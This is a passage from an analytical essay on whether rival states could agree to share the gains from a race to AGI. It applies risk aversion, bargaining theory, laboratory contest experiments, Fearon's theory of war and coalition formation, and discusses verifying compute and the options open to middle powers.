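A government that expects to win sees getting half the prize as losing the other half, and would rather gamble than accept the split. If both governments think this way, no deal is possible, even though they agree that the odds are even. The surplus is also small in the other rows, at most 9% of the prize, because a curve with an exponent of 0.88 is almost a straight line. But the 0.88 estimate comes from choices over modest sums of money, and people may become far more cautious when they could lose nine-tenths of what they have.

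Political scientists have used the theory to explain foreign policy. McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (2001) applied it to American decisions. O'Neill discusses other work by McDermott that contrasts Britain and France, which intervened at Suez in 1956, with the United States, which stayed out. Jack Levy suggested that leaders who have lost territory, reputation or support at home take excessive risks to recover them.

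O'Neill is sceptical of much of this evidence. A leader who chooses an uncertain course may simply think it the better bet, and nobody can call a risk "excessive" without saying what a risk-neutral leader would have done. Researchers have also tended to pick decisions that turned out badly, such as Kennedy's Bay of Pigs invasion rather than his later blockade of Cuba. O'Neill thinks the cases can support comparisons, for example that Britain and France were more willing to gamble than the United States. Even such comparisons matter for pooling, because a government that thinks it is slipping behind might refuse terms it would have accepted when it felt secure.

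Leaders can also gamble for reasons that have nothing to do with their country's interests. Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023), in *Do groups fight more?*, list such agency problems among the standard explanations of conflict, alongside private information, broken promises and indivisible prizes. In a well-known 1994 account, George Downs and David Rocke described one such problem, which they called gambling for resurrection. Citizens often can't tell whether a war was a sensible risk, so they judge their leader by the result. A leader who is already losing expects to be thrown out, so they have little to fear from a worse defeat and much to gain from an unlikely victory.

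Suppose a president has a 20% chance of staying in office after signing a pooling agreement, because voters would regard it as surrender. Winning the AGI race would save the president's career, and the chance of winning is 50%. The president will prefer to race even if every citizen would be better off with half the prize. A popular president with a 90% chance of surviving the treaty has the opposite incentive, and might sign a deal that is bad for the country. If the race will end after the next election, the treaty would hurt the president politically now, and a successor would get the credit if it later rescued the country.

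### Contests and sure payments in the laboratory

Ke, Morath and Seelos tested whether people take a sure payment when theory predicts that they should, in an experiment with 368 students at Wuhan University. In the basic version, two players each chose between a sure 52 tokens and a contest for a prize of 200. In the contest, both players spent tokens that they did not get back, and each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending. If the players disagreed about whether to compete, a coin toss decided.

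Two players who cared only about money would each spend 50 tokens in the contest, win half the time and make 50 on average, so they should have preferred the guaranteed 52. Yet individual players chose the contest 55% of the time over 24 rounds. Across all versions of the experiment, players in the contest spent an average of 75 to 83 tokens and made only 20 to 34.

Two results suggest why players chose to compete. Players who said they enjoyed competition, win or lose, chose the contest more often. When pairs of players faced a single opponent, the pairs chose the contest 71% of the time and the single players 42%. Many pairs expected to win more than half of these contests, but each side won about half. Governments that control large national programmes might overrate their chances in a similar way.

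The sure payment in this experiment was only about half of an even share of the prize. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, offered players in Munich much better terms. Two players could split a prize of 549 points or fight over it in a similar contest, where effort cost the weaker player more. A computer proposed a split that gave each player more than they were predicted to earn by fighting.

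| Difference in strength | Proposed split (stronger, weaker) | Predicted earnings from fighting | How often the stronger player refused | How often the weaker player refused | How often they fought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 305, 244 | 169, 108 | 9% | 30% | 34% |
| Large | 427, 122 | 332, 27 | 9% | 33% | 36% |

The weaker players refused most often, although in the second row the offer was more than four times what they could expect from fighting. Herbst and colleagues attribute this to a concern for rank, because the weaker player could finish ahead only by fighting and winning. When they also offered an even split to players of nearly equal strength, the slightly stronger players refused 35% of the time and the slightly weaker ones only 8%. However, many participants never refused an offer, and the weaker players' refusal rate fell to about 20% in later rounds.

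This suggests that a laggard might reject a small share of a pool even if it was generous on paper, while a leader might resent an even share. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that former allies were also more likely to fight over their winnings if the proposed division was unequal. Herbst and colleagues found that a 70–30 split between equally strong players raised the rate of fighting from 24% to 55%.

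Players may also fight because sharing has continuing costs. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, consider two rivals who can share a prize in every period but must keep paying for weapons to defend their shares. A fight destroys part of the current prize and eliminates the loser, so the winner no longer needs weapons.

Suppose two sides can split a prize of 100 units per period or fight over it. Weapons cost each side 10 per period, and a fight destroys 20 units but leaves the winner with no rival to arm against. Fighting lowers each side's average earnings from 40 to 30 in the current period but raises them from 40 to 50 in every later one. A risk-neutral player does better by fighting if there is more than a 50% chance that each period will lead to another. McBride and Skaperdas varied this chance in a laboratory experiment, and players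 chose conflict more often when another round was more likely. A state might therefore want supremacy only to stop paying for defense against a rival. Governments should subtract the cost of defending a guaranteed share before they compare it with racing for the lead.

These experiments are weak evidence of how much governments fear losing nearly everything. The students in Wuhan earned about $10 each, and few people value the tenth dollar noticeably less than the first. The experiments are better evidence that enjoyment, overconfidence and rank can outweigh a modest financial advantage. In the standard example, a state values an even split fifty times as much as the race, so those motives would have to be far stronger to make it refuse the split.

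### Aims that grow with resources

Some actors value their last unit of resources as much as their first. An ideological movement might want to convert as many people as possible, and a government committed to a moral view might want to create as many happy lives as it could. Twice the resources would achieve about twice as much, so these actors have no reason to prefer a sure 5,000 units to an even chance of 10,000 or nothing. Forethought suggests that impartial moral aims in general may fit this pattern better than self-interested ones.

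Such a movement would demand about 5,000 units to give up its chance of leading, whereas a state with logarithmic utility would demand 100. The two could agree, because together they need about 5,100 of the 10,000 units, but the movement would get more than half. Two such movements would together demand about 10,000 units, which would leave no surplus to share.

A movement that needed a critical mass of resources would ask for still more. If its utility grew with the square of its resources, it would refuse anything below about 7,070 units. One such movement could make a deal with a cautious state, but two would together need about 14,140 units.

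Actors with proportional aims could also insure others, as Annie insured Bob. In the standard example, a movement could guarantee its rival 1,000 units whoever won and keep the other 9,000. The movement's average would rise from about 5,000 units to 9,000, and a rival with logarithmic utility would get ten times what the race was worth to it. But the rival would have only a ninth of the movement's resources. If it needed a third as much as the movement had to deter an attack, it would insist on 2,500 units.

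## What share each state would accept when the odds are unequal or disputed

A state that thinks it is ahead in the race for AGI will want more than half of the pool. How much more it can get depends on the point at which each side would sooner race. State A signs only if its guaranteed share s is worth at least as much to it as its gamble, which in the standard example means

u(s) ≥ p × u(10,000) + (1 − p) × u(1),

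where p is A's chance of winning. This is A's participation condition. With logarithmic utility the right-hand side comes to 4p, so A needs at least 10^(4p) units. B wins with probability 1 − p and needs at least 10^(4(1 − p)). The surplus is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after both minimums.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum (logarithmic utility) | Laggard's minimum (logarithmic utility) | Surplus (logarithmic utility) | Surplus (square-root utility) |
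|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 units | 100 units | 98.0% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 631 units | 16 units | 93.5% | 41.2% |
| 90% | 3,981 units | 2.5 units | 60.2% | 17.6% |
| 95% | 6,310 units | 1.6 units | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| 99% | 9,120 units | 1.1 units | 8.8% | 1.9% |

Forethought gives the logarithmic surplus at 50%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and the other figures follow from the same condition. A laggard would accept a very small share, because a small chance of 10,000 units is worth little to a state that will probably end up with 1. The leader's minimum share rises slowly at first and then steeply as its odds improve. With a 70% chance of leading, it would accept 6% of the prize, but with a 99% chance it would need 91%.

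Some split is acceptable to both states at all but the most extreme odds, but the gain over competing for the whole prize may be too small to justify a treaty. If both have square-root utility and one is 99% likely to win, spending 2% of the prize on inspectors and lawyers would wipe out the gain.

Both states will accept an even split only if neither is too far ahead. With logarithmic utility, a state with chance p of leading accepts 5,000 units if 4p is at most log 5,000 (about 3.70), so p can't exceed about 92%. The same limit applies to its rival, so each state's chance must be between about 8% and 92%. With square-root utility, the range narrows to between 30% and 70%.

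### Where in the range to settle

If the leader has a 90% chance of winning and both states have logarithmic utility, the leader would accept any share of at least 3,981 of the 10,000 units, and the laggard would accept as few as 3. Both would prefer any split between these limits to racing, but they would still have to bargain over about 6,000 units.

With an even split, nobody has to establish the odds. Each government compares 5,000 units with its prospects without a deal, then accepts or declines. Neither can improve its terms by bluffing, since its share would be the same whatever it claimed about its AI programme.

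The shares could instead match the odds, at 9,000 and 1,000 units. MacAskill and Moorhouse used this rule when they compared a guaranteed 20% of the world's power with a 20% chance of all of it. Each state receives almost exactly its average payoff from racing, so by Jensen's inequality nearly any risk-averse state gains, and the negotiators don't need to know its utility function. But they do need to agree on the odds, and each side has a reason to exaggerate its chances because every percentage point is worth 100 units.

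A third approach starts from the conditions a reasonable bargain should meet. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed that the parties shouldn't settle for one bargain if another would be better for both, and that they should gain equally if their positions are identical. If they would choose a bargain from a long list, they should still choose it when other options are removed. The units in which each party's utility is measured shouldn't affect the result, since they are arbitrary. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to maximise the product of the two parties' gains in utility over having no agreement. Borch used the same rule for insurance treaties.

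If the leader gets a units, the product is

(log a − 3.6) × (log(10,000 − a) − 0.4),

where 3.6 and 0.4 are the values of racing to the leader and the laggard. It peaks when a is about 8,850. The leader does so well because the race is already worth a lot to it, so an even split gives it a gain of only 0.10 against the laggard's 3.30. Moving another 1,000 units to the leader raises its gain by about 80% and cuts the laggard's by about 3%, so the product rises. The laggard still ends up with 1,150 units, hundreds of times what the race was worth to it.

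Economists have disputed the condition about striking options off the list more than any other. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from different conditions and derived a rule that gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. Here that fraction is about 82%, which would leave the leader with roughly 8,490 units.

| Rule, at 90% odds | Leader | Laggard |
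|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Each state's minimum plus half the surplus | 6,989 | 3,011 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 8,490 | 1,510 |
| Nash | 8,850 | 1,150 |
| Shares equal to the odds | 9,000 | 1,000 |

Nash's answer stays close to the odds in other cases too, giving the leader about 6,890 units at 70% and 9,850 at 99%. However, Nash assumed that the bargainers were equally skilled and each fully knew the other's preferences, but governments have reasons to hide theirs. A state that seems desperate to avoid defeat will get worse terms, as the more cautious of Borch's two parties did.

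Risk aversion can sometimes help a state, however. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements with uncertain outcomes that might leave a party worse off than no agreement. The more risk-averse party can get better terms in such agreements because it needs more compensation for taking the risk. A state might be in this position if the treaty required it to slow its AI programme and it doubted that a rival that led in AGI would hand over the promised share.

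### When both sides overrate themselves

Now suppose that the two states disagree about the odds, and each puts its own chance of winning at q, which is above 50%. They can't both be right, but each bargains on its own belief. If they have the same utility function, they ask for the same minimum, and the two minimums fit into 10,000 units only if neither is more than half. A fixed split can therefore satisfy both only if

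q × u(10,000) + (1 − q) × u(1) ≤ u(5,000).

For risk-neutral states, this means that q can be no more than 4,999/9,999, just under 50%, so any shared optimism rules out a deal. With square-root utility, 100q + (1 − q) must be at most 70.7, so the limit on q is about 70%. With logarithmic utility, 4q must be at most 3.70, so the limit is about 92%. If a state values losing at 0 and winning at 1, the limit equals the value it places on half the prize.

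The limits also depend on how much the loser is left with. The second column below uses the milder fallback, in which the loser has 1,000 units and half the total is 5,500.

| Utility function | Highest q that allows a fixed split, fallback of 1 | Highest q that allows a fixed split, fallback of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| r (risk-neutral) | 50% | 50% |
| Square root of r | 70% | 62% |
| Logarithm of r | 92% | 74% |
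| Minus one over r | 99.99% | 91% |

Overconfident states agree to pool because they fear defeat. A government that expects to become much richer even if it loses can risk acting on its own judgment. Rivalry also lowers the limit. If each state dislikes its rival's success half as much as it values its own (θ = 0.5, as defined in the previous section), the limit under logarithmic utility and the harsh fallback falls from 92% to 64%. With θ = 0.9, it falls to 52%.

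Two states can sometimes reach a deal even if one is more overconfident than the other. With logarithmic utility and no rivalry, a government that put its own chance of leading at 95% could still reach a deal with one that put its own at 89%, although their estimates add up to 184%. This result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. With square-root utility, governments that put their own chances at 80% and 60% would together demand slightly more than the whole prize, so no fixed split could satisfy both.

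States that disagree too much for a fixed split could still agree to pay the winner a bonus. The bonus would reduce the benefit of insurance if they agreed on the odds, but two optimists each expect to collect it. Suppose both have logarithmic utility and each is 95% sure of winning. Neither would accept half, since each values racing as much as 6,310 guaranteed units. But both would accept a treaty that gave the winner 9,500 units and the loser 500, which each would value at about 8,200 guaranteed units. The loser would get far less than half, but still 500 times the fallback. The treaty would need a clear test of who had won, and risk-neutral optimists would still refuse it.

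### How two governments can both expect to win

Political scientists have studied a very similar problem in war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the observation that war destroys things, so both sides should prefer to agree beforehand on roughly the division that fighting would produce. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of all of it. If both are risk-neutral, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B fractions c_A and c_B of the disputed value, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B.

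Fearon calls the set of deals that both states prefer to war the bargaining range, and notes that for risk-averse states it would exist even if war took no lives or resources. A pool also relies on risk aversion. In the standard example, racing uses no resources, so the whole range comes from risk aversion. If racing did use resources, the range would be wider.

False optimism shrinks the range of splits that both sides would accept. If both are certain of victory in the $100 dispute, each values war at $80, and no split gives both that much. If they are equally confident, they can agree only when each puts its chance of winning at 70% or less, because a 70% chance of $100, less the $20 cost of war, is worth half the money.

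Fearon considers three ways leaders could come to hold such conflicting beliefs. Nationalism or emotion might distort their judgment, analysts might read the same evidence differently because the world is complicated, or each side might know things the other does not. Only the last is fully rational on a standard definition, under which people with identical information should reach identical estimates. Even then, the two sides could share what they know and find a bargain both preferred to war. So Fearon argues that private information causes war only when states also have an incentive to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it because revealing its plans would help the enemy counter them.

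The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 is Fearon's main example of the second incentive. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and refused repeated Japanese offers of compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew how far its own army had improved. It might have gained from correcting Russia's estimate of the odds, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining how it planned to win could have ruined the plan.

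A government with a secret AI breakthrough would face the same difficulty. It could claim a larger share by revealing the breakthrough, but its rival might then copy it or speed up. A government without a breakthrough could claim to have one. Fearon shows that if a state can make announcements without sacrificing anything, it will make whichever one gets it the best terms, so its rival learns nothing from them. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as mobilising an army, are more convincing. The obvious equivalent in AI is spending enormous sums on chips and power stations, which is hard to tell apart from racing.

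Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that a rational government should reconsider its optimism when its rival turns down a good offer. They imagine Alice and Bob each rolling a die and seeing only their own number. Each then decides whether to bet on having the higher one, and the bet goes ahead, at a small cost to both, only if both agree. Alice might think a 4 is good enough. But if Bob bets only with a 4 or better, her 4 can't win. She should therefore bet only on a 5 or a 6, and so should he, which makes a 5 a bad bet as well. Even a 6 can then only tie, so neither ever bets. Fey and Ramsay conclude that if war needs the consent of both sides, mutual optimism cannot cause it among rational states.

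The argument is less reassuring for a race, because a state cannot call off a race alone, as either party can with the bet. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar object to the original argument on these grounds, saying that it lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In their own model, one state makes a single offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. A large enough offer will satisfy either type. A smaller one concedes less but leads to war if the opponent is strong, and a rational state will sometimes take that risk.

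Their model is easy to apply to pooling. Suppose A makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to B, whose chance of winning is either 90% (strong) or 50% (weak), and only B knows which. With logarithmic utility, A can offer 3,981 units, which B will accept in either case, or 100 units, which B will accept only if it is weak. Refusal would be so bad for A that it should make the low offer only if it thinks B has less than about a 6% chance of being strong. With square-root utility, the two offers are 8,118 and 2,550 units, and A should make the low one if it thinks that chance is below about 57%. Private information therefore threatens a pool much more if states are only mildly afraid of losing.

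Two governments could share their secret information about AI and still disagree about the odds. Researchers who read the same papers make very different forecasts, and nobody has seen a race to AGI finish.

### Showing strength without giving away secrets

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, points out that analysts can estimate the capacity of data centres from satellite images. It is much harder to tell which algorithms are running inside or how capable a rival's unreleased models are, and analysts might need spies to find out.

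A government could demonstrate its strength by having its best model solve hard problems that its rival chooses, under supervision. It would have to reveal the answers but not the model. Demonstrating weakness is harder, because a state that scores badly might be holding back a better model. The test therefore shows only the minimum a state can do, but a leader also needs to know that a rival that seems weak isn't about to overtake it.

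Several techniques are meant to let one state check what another's computers have done without seeing everything. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes one in which the owner of the computers states what they computed, and an outside verifier chooses some of those claims to check. The verifier can rerun the computation on its own machines, or the owner can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a result is correct without revealing the inputs. Because machines round numbers slightly differently, a cheating owner could previously blame rounding for mismatched results. The paper's method prevents this by reproducing every rounding decision in software.

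Chips can also include a sealed area that protects code and data even from the machine's owner, and Nvidia's H100 already has one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer could use this area to prove facts about a computation without revealing the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or its training data. But the paper cites an assessment that detailed checks of this kind aren't yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data.

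Other methods monitor a whole site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world, so that neither state has to trust the other's chips. It does not address undeclared data centres. Electricity use can also be monitored, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone cannot rule out hidden work, partly because the owner can claim to be processing data that take less energy than the data it is really using.

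For now, states would probably have to rely on human inspectors to verify an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many of the ideal verification tools don't exist yet, but that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China each run its own verification, using satellites and intercepted signals, alongside an international agency. Agency staff who leaked secrets would face criminal penalties. That might protect a company's designs, but a government would still worry about inspectors who reported to a foreign intelligence service.

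Sharing evidence can also lead a rival to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof that its AI has a dangerous capability. The proof helps others defend themselves, but it is also a sign that the laboratory is ahead, so a competitor may speed up in response. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. In the model, adding a confidential channel makes each public warning less likely to provoke a competitor. Governments exchanging evidence for a pool would have a similar reason to keep it between themselves, though the rival they most fear provoking is the government they are negotiating with.

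Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that openness can make a race safer or more dangerous. In their model, two states trade safety against speed. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. Making capabilities public is usually safer than keeping them private, except when a small lead nearly guarantees victory, as many people expect in a race to AGI. Secrecy can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

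Whether evidence about the odds helps a pool depends on what the states believed before they saw it. With logarithmic utility, two governments that each put their own chance at 90% together demand 7,962 of the 10,000 units, leaving a surplus of about 20% of the prize. If evidence convinces both that one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the surplus rises to 60%. But if both had thought the odds were even, the same evidence would cut the surplus from 98% to 60%. Roussel and colleagues similarly note that certainty about how to reach superintelligence might encourage a confident frontrunner to race. Two governments that already put the odds near even would do better to sign an even split without looking further into each other's programmes.

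States that agreed on the odds could still disagree about what each deserves. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises a scenario in which the United States and China accept close monitoring of nearly all the world's AI computing. Friedman argues that verification can't create a bargain if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. Washington might reject terms that let China catch up, while Beijing might regard terms that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. In the standard example, a 90% leader and a 10% laggard have a bargaining range thousands of units wide. They can reach a deal within it only if the leader is willing to give something up and the laggard will accept second place.

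## Which states can form a pool, and which losses no pool can cover

A pool has gains to share only if one of its members wins. A pool of two states meets this condition automatically if they are the only contenders, but with more contenders, its value depends on which states join. Members will offer a share to a state that might otherwise win, that supplies something the contenders need, or that could obstruct them. A state that can do none of these things has no bargaining power.

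### One leader and five small contenders

Suppose six states race with the payoffs of the standard example. One has a 75% chance of winning and the other five have 5% each. With logarithmic utility, the race is worth as much to the leader as a guaranteed 10^(4 × 0.75), or 1,000 units, and as much to each of the others as a guaranteed 10^(4 × 0.05), or about 1.6 units.

The five small states could agree to divide the prize equally whenever one of them wins. Each would then have a 25% chance of 2,000 units and a 75% chance of 1 unit. The average utility is 0.25 × 3.30, or about 0.83, so membership is worth about 6.7 units. That is four times what each state had alone, but less than the 10 units it owns today. The leader wins three times in four, and the five members then have only five units to share, even if they all keep their promises.

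If the leader joins, one of the members is certain to win, so every state can have a guaranteed amount.

| Arrangement | Value to the leader | Value to each small state |
|---|---|---|
| All six race alone | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| The five pool without the leader | 1,000 | 6.7 |
| All six pool, equal shares | 1,667 | 1,667 |
| All six pool, shares equal to the odds | 7,500 | 500 |
| All six pool, leader drives the hardest bargain | 9,967 | 6.7 |

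The six states need a total of only about 1,033 units to be as well off as they would be if the leader did not join, so about 90% of the prize is surplus. Having their own pool mainly helps the small states bargain, and only a little, because it raises the minimum each would accept from 1.6 units to 6.7.

With square-root utility, the race is worth about 5,660 units to the leader, so it would refuse an equal share but accept 7,500 units. The small states would accept 500 each, since their own pool is worth only about 142 to each.

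Pools that insure against ordinary recessions depend much less on any one member. Imbs and Mauro (2007), in *Pooling Risk Among Countries*, searched for the best groups among 74 countries and found that adding members brought negligible benefit after about seven. In a later version, Callen, Imbs and Mauro estimated that a group of seven could get up to two-thirds of the benefit of a worldwide pool. A country whose bad years fall in the others' good years is especially useful to such a pool, and Imbs and Mauro calculate that the others could pay it to join. The AGI leader is an extreme case, because it wins exactly when the five small states lose. It can therefore ask for a large share even though it also gains from the insurance.

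### Chips, sabotage and bargaining power

A state can also matter because it affects other states' odds. Suppose a seventh state has no AI programme of its own but makes chip equipment that the leader uses. Losing the equipment would cut the leader's chance of winning from 75% to 50%, and the value of the race to the leader from 1,000 units to 100. To keep it, the leader would promise the supplier up to about 9,540 of the 10,000 units if it won, because a 75% chance of the remaining 460 or so is still worth 100. With square-root utility, the most it would promise is about 5,510.

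The supplier would get much less if the leader could buy the equipment elsewhere or learn to make it. A country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers find other sources, according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a June 2026 workshop. Washington can also restrict sales of some equipment made abroad, because its export rules cover products that use American technology.

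Analysts disagree about how openly to use this leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the American industry depends on lithography machines, optics and memory chips from Europe, Japan and South Korea, but advises those countries not to use them to apply pressure. A Forethought newsletter post on middle powers recommends a "chips for frontier access" deal, with a credible threat to sell to China if the United States refuses.

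That threat works because Washington and Beijing are rivals. If they had already agreed to share the gains from AGI, a supplier could still threaten to delay both, but neither would lose much if the supplier shifted the odds toward the other. Middle powers with something to sell therefore have a reason to bargain before the two leaders settle, or to insist on being part of the settlement.

The ability to obstruct can give a state as much bargaining power as a chance of winning. A 5% chance that an outsider destroys the prize poses the same risk to a pool's members as a 5% chance that it takes the prize. Forethought suggests that allies could demand kill switches on American data centres, to use if the United States cut off their access to AI, and that nuclear-armed middle powers should preserve their ability to retaliate. But carrying out a threat to obstruct would gain a state little and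 might start a war, so others may not believe it. Giving one state a share in return for not obstructing could also encourage more states to acquire the means to obstruct.

### Holdouts and breakaway groups

A pool is much more valuable when every contender belongs to it, so the last state to sign has strong bargaining power. Suppose the leader and four of the small states have agreed on equal shares of 2,000 units. The remaining state still has a 5% chance of winning and leaving them with 1 unit each, so under logarithmic utility each member's position is worth only about 1,370 guaranteed units. Each would give up about 630 units to remove that risk. The last state could therefore hold out for as much as 3,160 units, over six times a share proportional to its odds.

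Each small state would like to be the last to sign, but five shares of that size would add up to more than the whole prize. They might all delay until it was too late. Members could discourage this by setting a deadline and going ahead without any state that missed it, but only if they were actually willing to accept the remaining risk.

Equal shares can also drive away the states that a pool most needs. Suppose six states have chances of winning of 45%, 25%, 15%, 8%, 5% and 2%, and square-root utility. An equal share is 1,667 units, but racing alone is worth about 2,070 to the strongest state, so it stays out. The pool's combined chance of winning drops to 55%, and membership is now worth about 627 units. Racing alone is worth 663 to the second state, so it leaves too. Membership is then worth 246 units to the third state and racing alone is worth 251, so it also leaves. The three weakest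 states remain, with a combined chance of 15%.

This is a form of adverse selection, the tendency of insurance to attract mainly people who expect to need it. Insurers usually respond by charging risky members more. *Sharing Risk Under Heterogeneity* considers mutual groups that don't do this, partly because they can't assess each member's risk perfectly. States have a similar difficulty when they can't verify each other's strength. If they knew each state's chance of leading, they could keep stronger members in the pool by giving them larger shares.

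Giving each state a share equal to its chance of winning also protects the pool against groups leaving together. Inside the pool, any group with a combined chance P of winning is certain to receive 10,000 × P units. If it leaves, it receives almost the same amount on average but risks losing nearly everything. If its members are risk-averse and leaving doesn't change anyone's chances, they can't all do better outside. Most arrangements that are much more generous to weak states lack this protection. If four states with no chance of winning joined the six contenders and all ten took equal shares, each would have 1,000 units. The six contenders could have 1,667 each by forming their own pool.

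*Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) studies such breakaways among villagers who share their harvests without written contracts. When several villagers have had a good year, they may refuse to help the others and start a smaller pool. The threat is credible only if the smaller pool would itself be stable. Genicot and Ray find that credible threats to leave limit how large a stable group can be, and that a greater need for insurance can make people share less.

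Their example has three villagers. If an extra unit of income is worth 72% more in a bad year than in a good one, all three can sustain a pool, but no two of them can. If it is worth 164% more, pairs can sustain a pool but the group of three cannot, because two lucky villagers can abandon the third and still insure each other. At 266%, the larger group's benefits are great enough to hold it together again. Fear of defeat in the AGI race could likewise make a pact among a few allies workable and a universal one harder to sustain. The comparison is loose, because villagers have a harvest every year and the race may happen only once.

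### What middle powers have proposed

The five small contenders resemble the middle powers, countries such as Japan, South Korea and the larger European states that have some of what AI requires but cannot match the United States or China. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from using its Fable and Mythos models. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the order. The episode made proposals for joint action more urgent.

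The most ambitious is a joint programme to build frontier models. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that countries without frontier AI must choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind. They could avoid both by combining their computing power, researchers and data. Such a programme would share the risk among its members and also increase their chance of winning. If it raised the five small states' combined chance from 25% to 40%, their pool would be worth about 21 units to each instead of 6.7. The leader's chance would fall to 60%, and the least it would accept in a wider deal would drop from 1,000 units to about 250.

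But 40% looks far out of reach, and even 25% is optimistic. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They are hopeful partly because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in other countries. Brookings doubts that middle powers can match the leaders, and proposes that they share major training runs, computing infrastructure and testing while concentrating on industrial AI. It thinks even this would take several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national programmes could plausibly provide only tens of billions.

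A leader could also break up their coalition by making separate offers. In the six-state example, suppose it offers one small state 100 units if either of them wins. The offer is worth about 40 guaranteed units to that state, compared with 6.7 in the small states' own pool. The leader's position also improves, from 1,000 units to about 1,570. The four remaining small states drop to about 4.8 units each, so they are even more likely to accept the next offer.

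Washington may already be moving in this direction. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries cooperating on AI supply chains. According to Brookings, the draft would bar recipients from combining membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the department sent it. The wording could cover a coalition of middle powers as easily as one led by China.

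Other proposals would have middle powers rely less on one another. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie Endowment colleagues, 2026) recommends finding positions in the supply chain that the leaders cannot do without. This leverage is useful in almost every future the paper considers, and most useful if AI improves quickly and the best models are far ahead of cheap alternatives. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists aligning with one superpower in return for guaranteed access as one option. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) would have middle powers compete at adopting AI in their governments and economies.

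Alignment and adoption mainly improve what a state has if someone else wins. That can be worth more than pooling with other weak states. If a small contender could raise its fallback from 1 unit to 10, its position would be worth about 14 units without a pool, twice what it would get from pooling with the other four at the original fallback. But the higher fallback would depend on the leader's goodwill. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, criticises the idea that Europe should build its industrial future around American AI labs, and expects this to lead to further capture. The June order supports her concern about access, though it doesn't show that Europe could afford an alternative.

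### States with nothing to trade

Many countries have no realistic chance of building AGI, supply nothing the leaders need and have little ability to obstruct them. If shares follow bargaining strength, these countries get none, because the others can form an equally safe pool without them. They could be left with the loser's 1 unit.

Including other countries could take only a small share of the prize. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to take 5,000 units each, and a hundred other countries would otherwise fall to 1 unit. Restoring them all to 10 would take 900 units, or 9% of the prize. The two leaders would still have 4,550 units each, 455 times what they started with.

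The moral case for covering countries that could never win is easiest to see from behind a veil of ignorance, because someone who did not know which country they would live in would want those countries covered. Real governments know a good deal about their position, and a poor country's government already knows it will not build AGI first. An agreement among contenders can therefore be fair to its members and still leave out most of the world's population.

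In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis also give reasons for sharing that might appeal to self-interested leaders. Leaders could make access to AI conditional on safety standards, gain allies against a rival, or help other countries detect pandemics that would otherwise spread across borders. In each case, a country that cannot affect who wins still has something to offer.

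Receiving benefits could still make poor countries more dependent. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that sharing is likely to reinforce the power of the United States and China, which would compete for influence by supplying AI, much as they do with foreign aid. It draws a comparison with global health, where poorer countries have shared genetic resources for research but have usually not received a fair return in products such as pandemic medicines. Clare and colleagues recognise the same danger and add that a leading state may see this dependence as an advantage.

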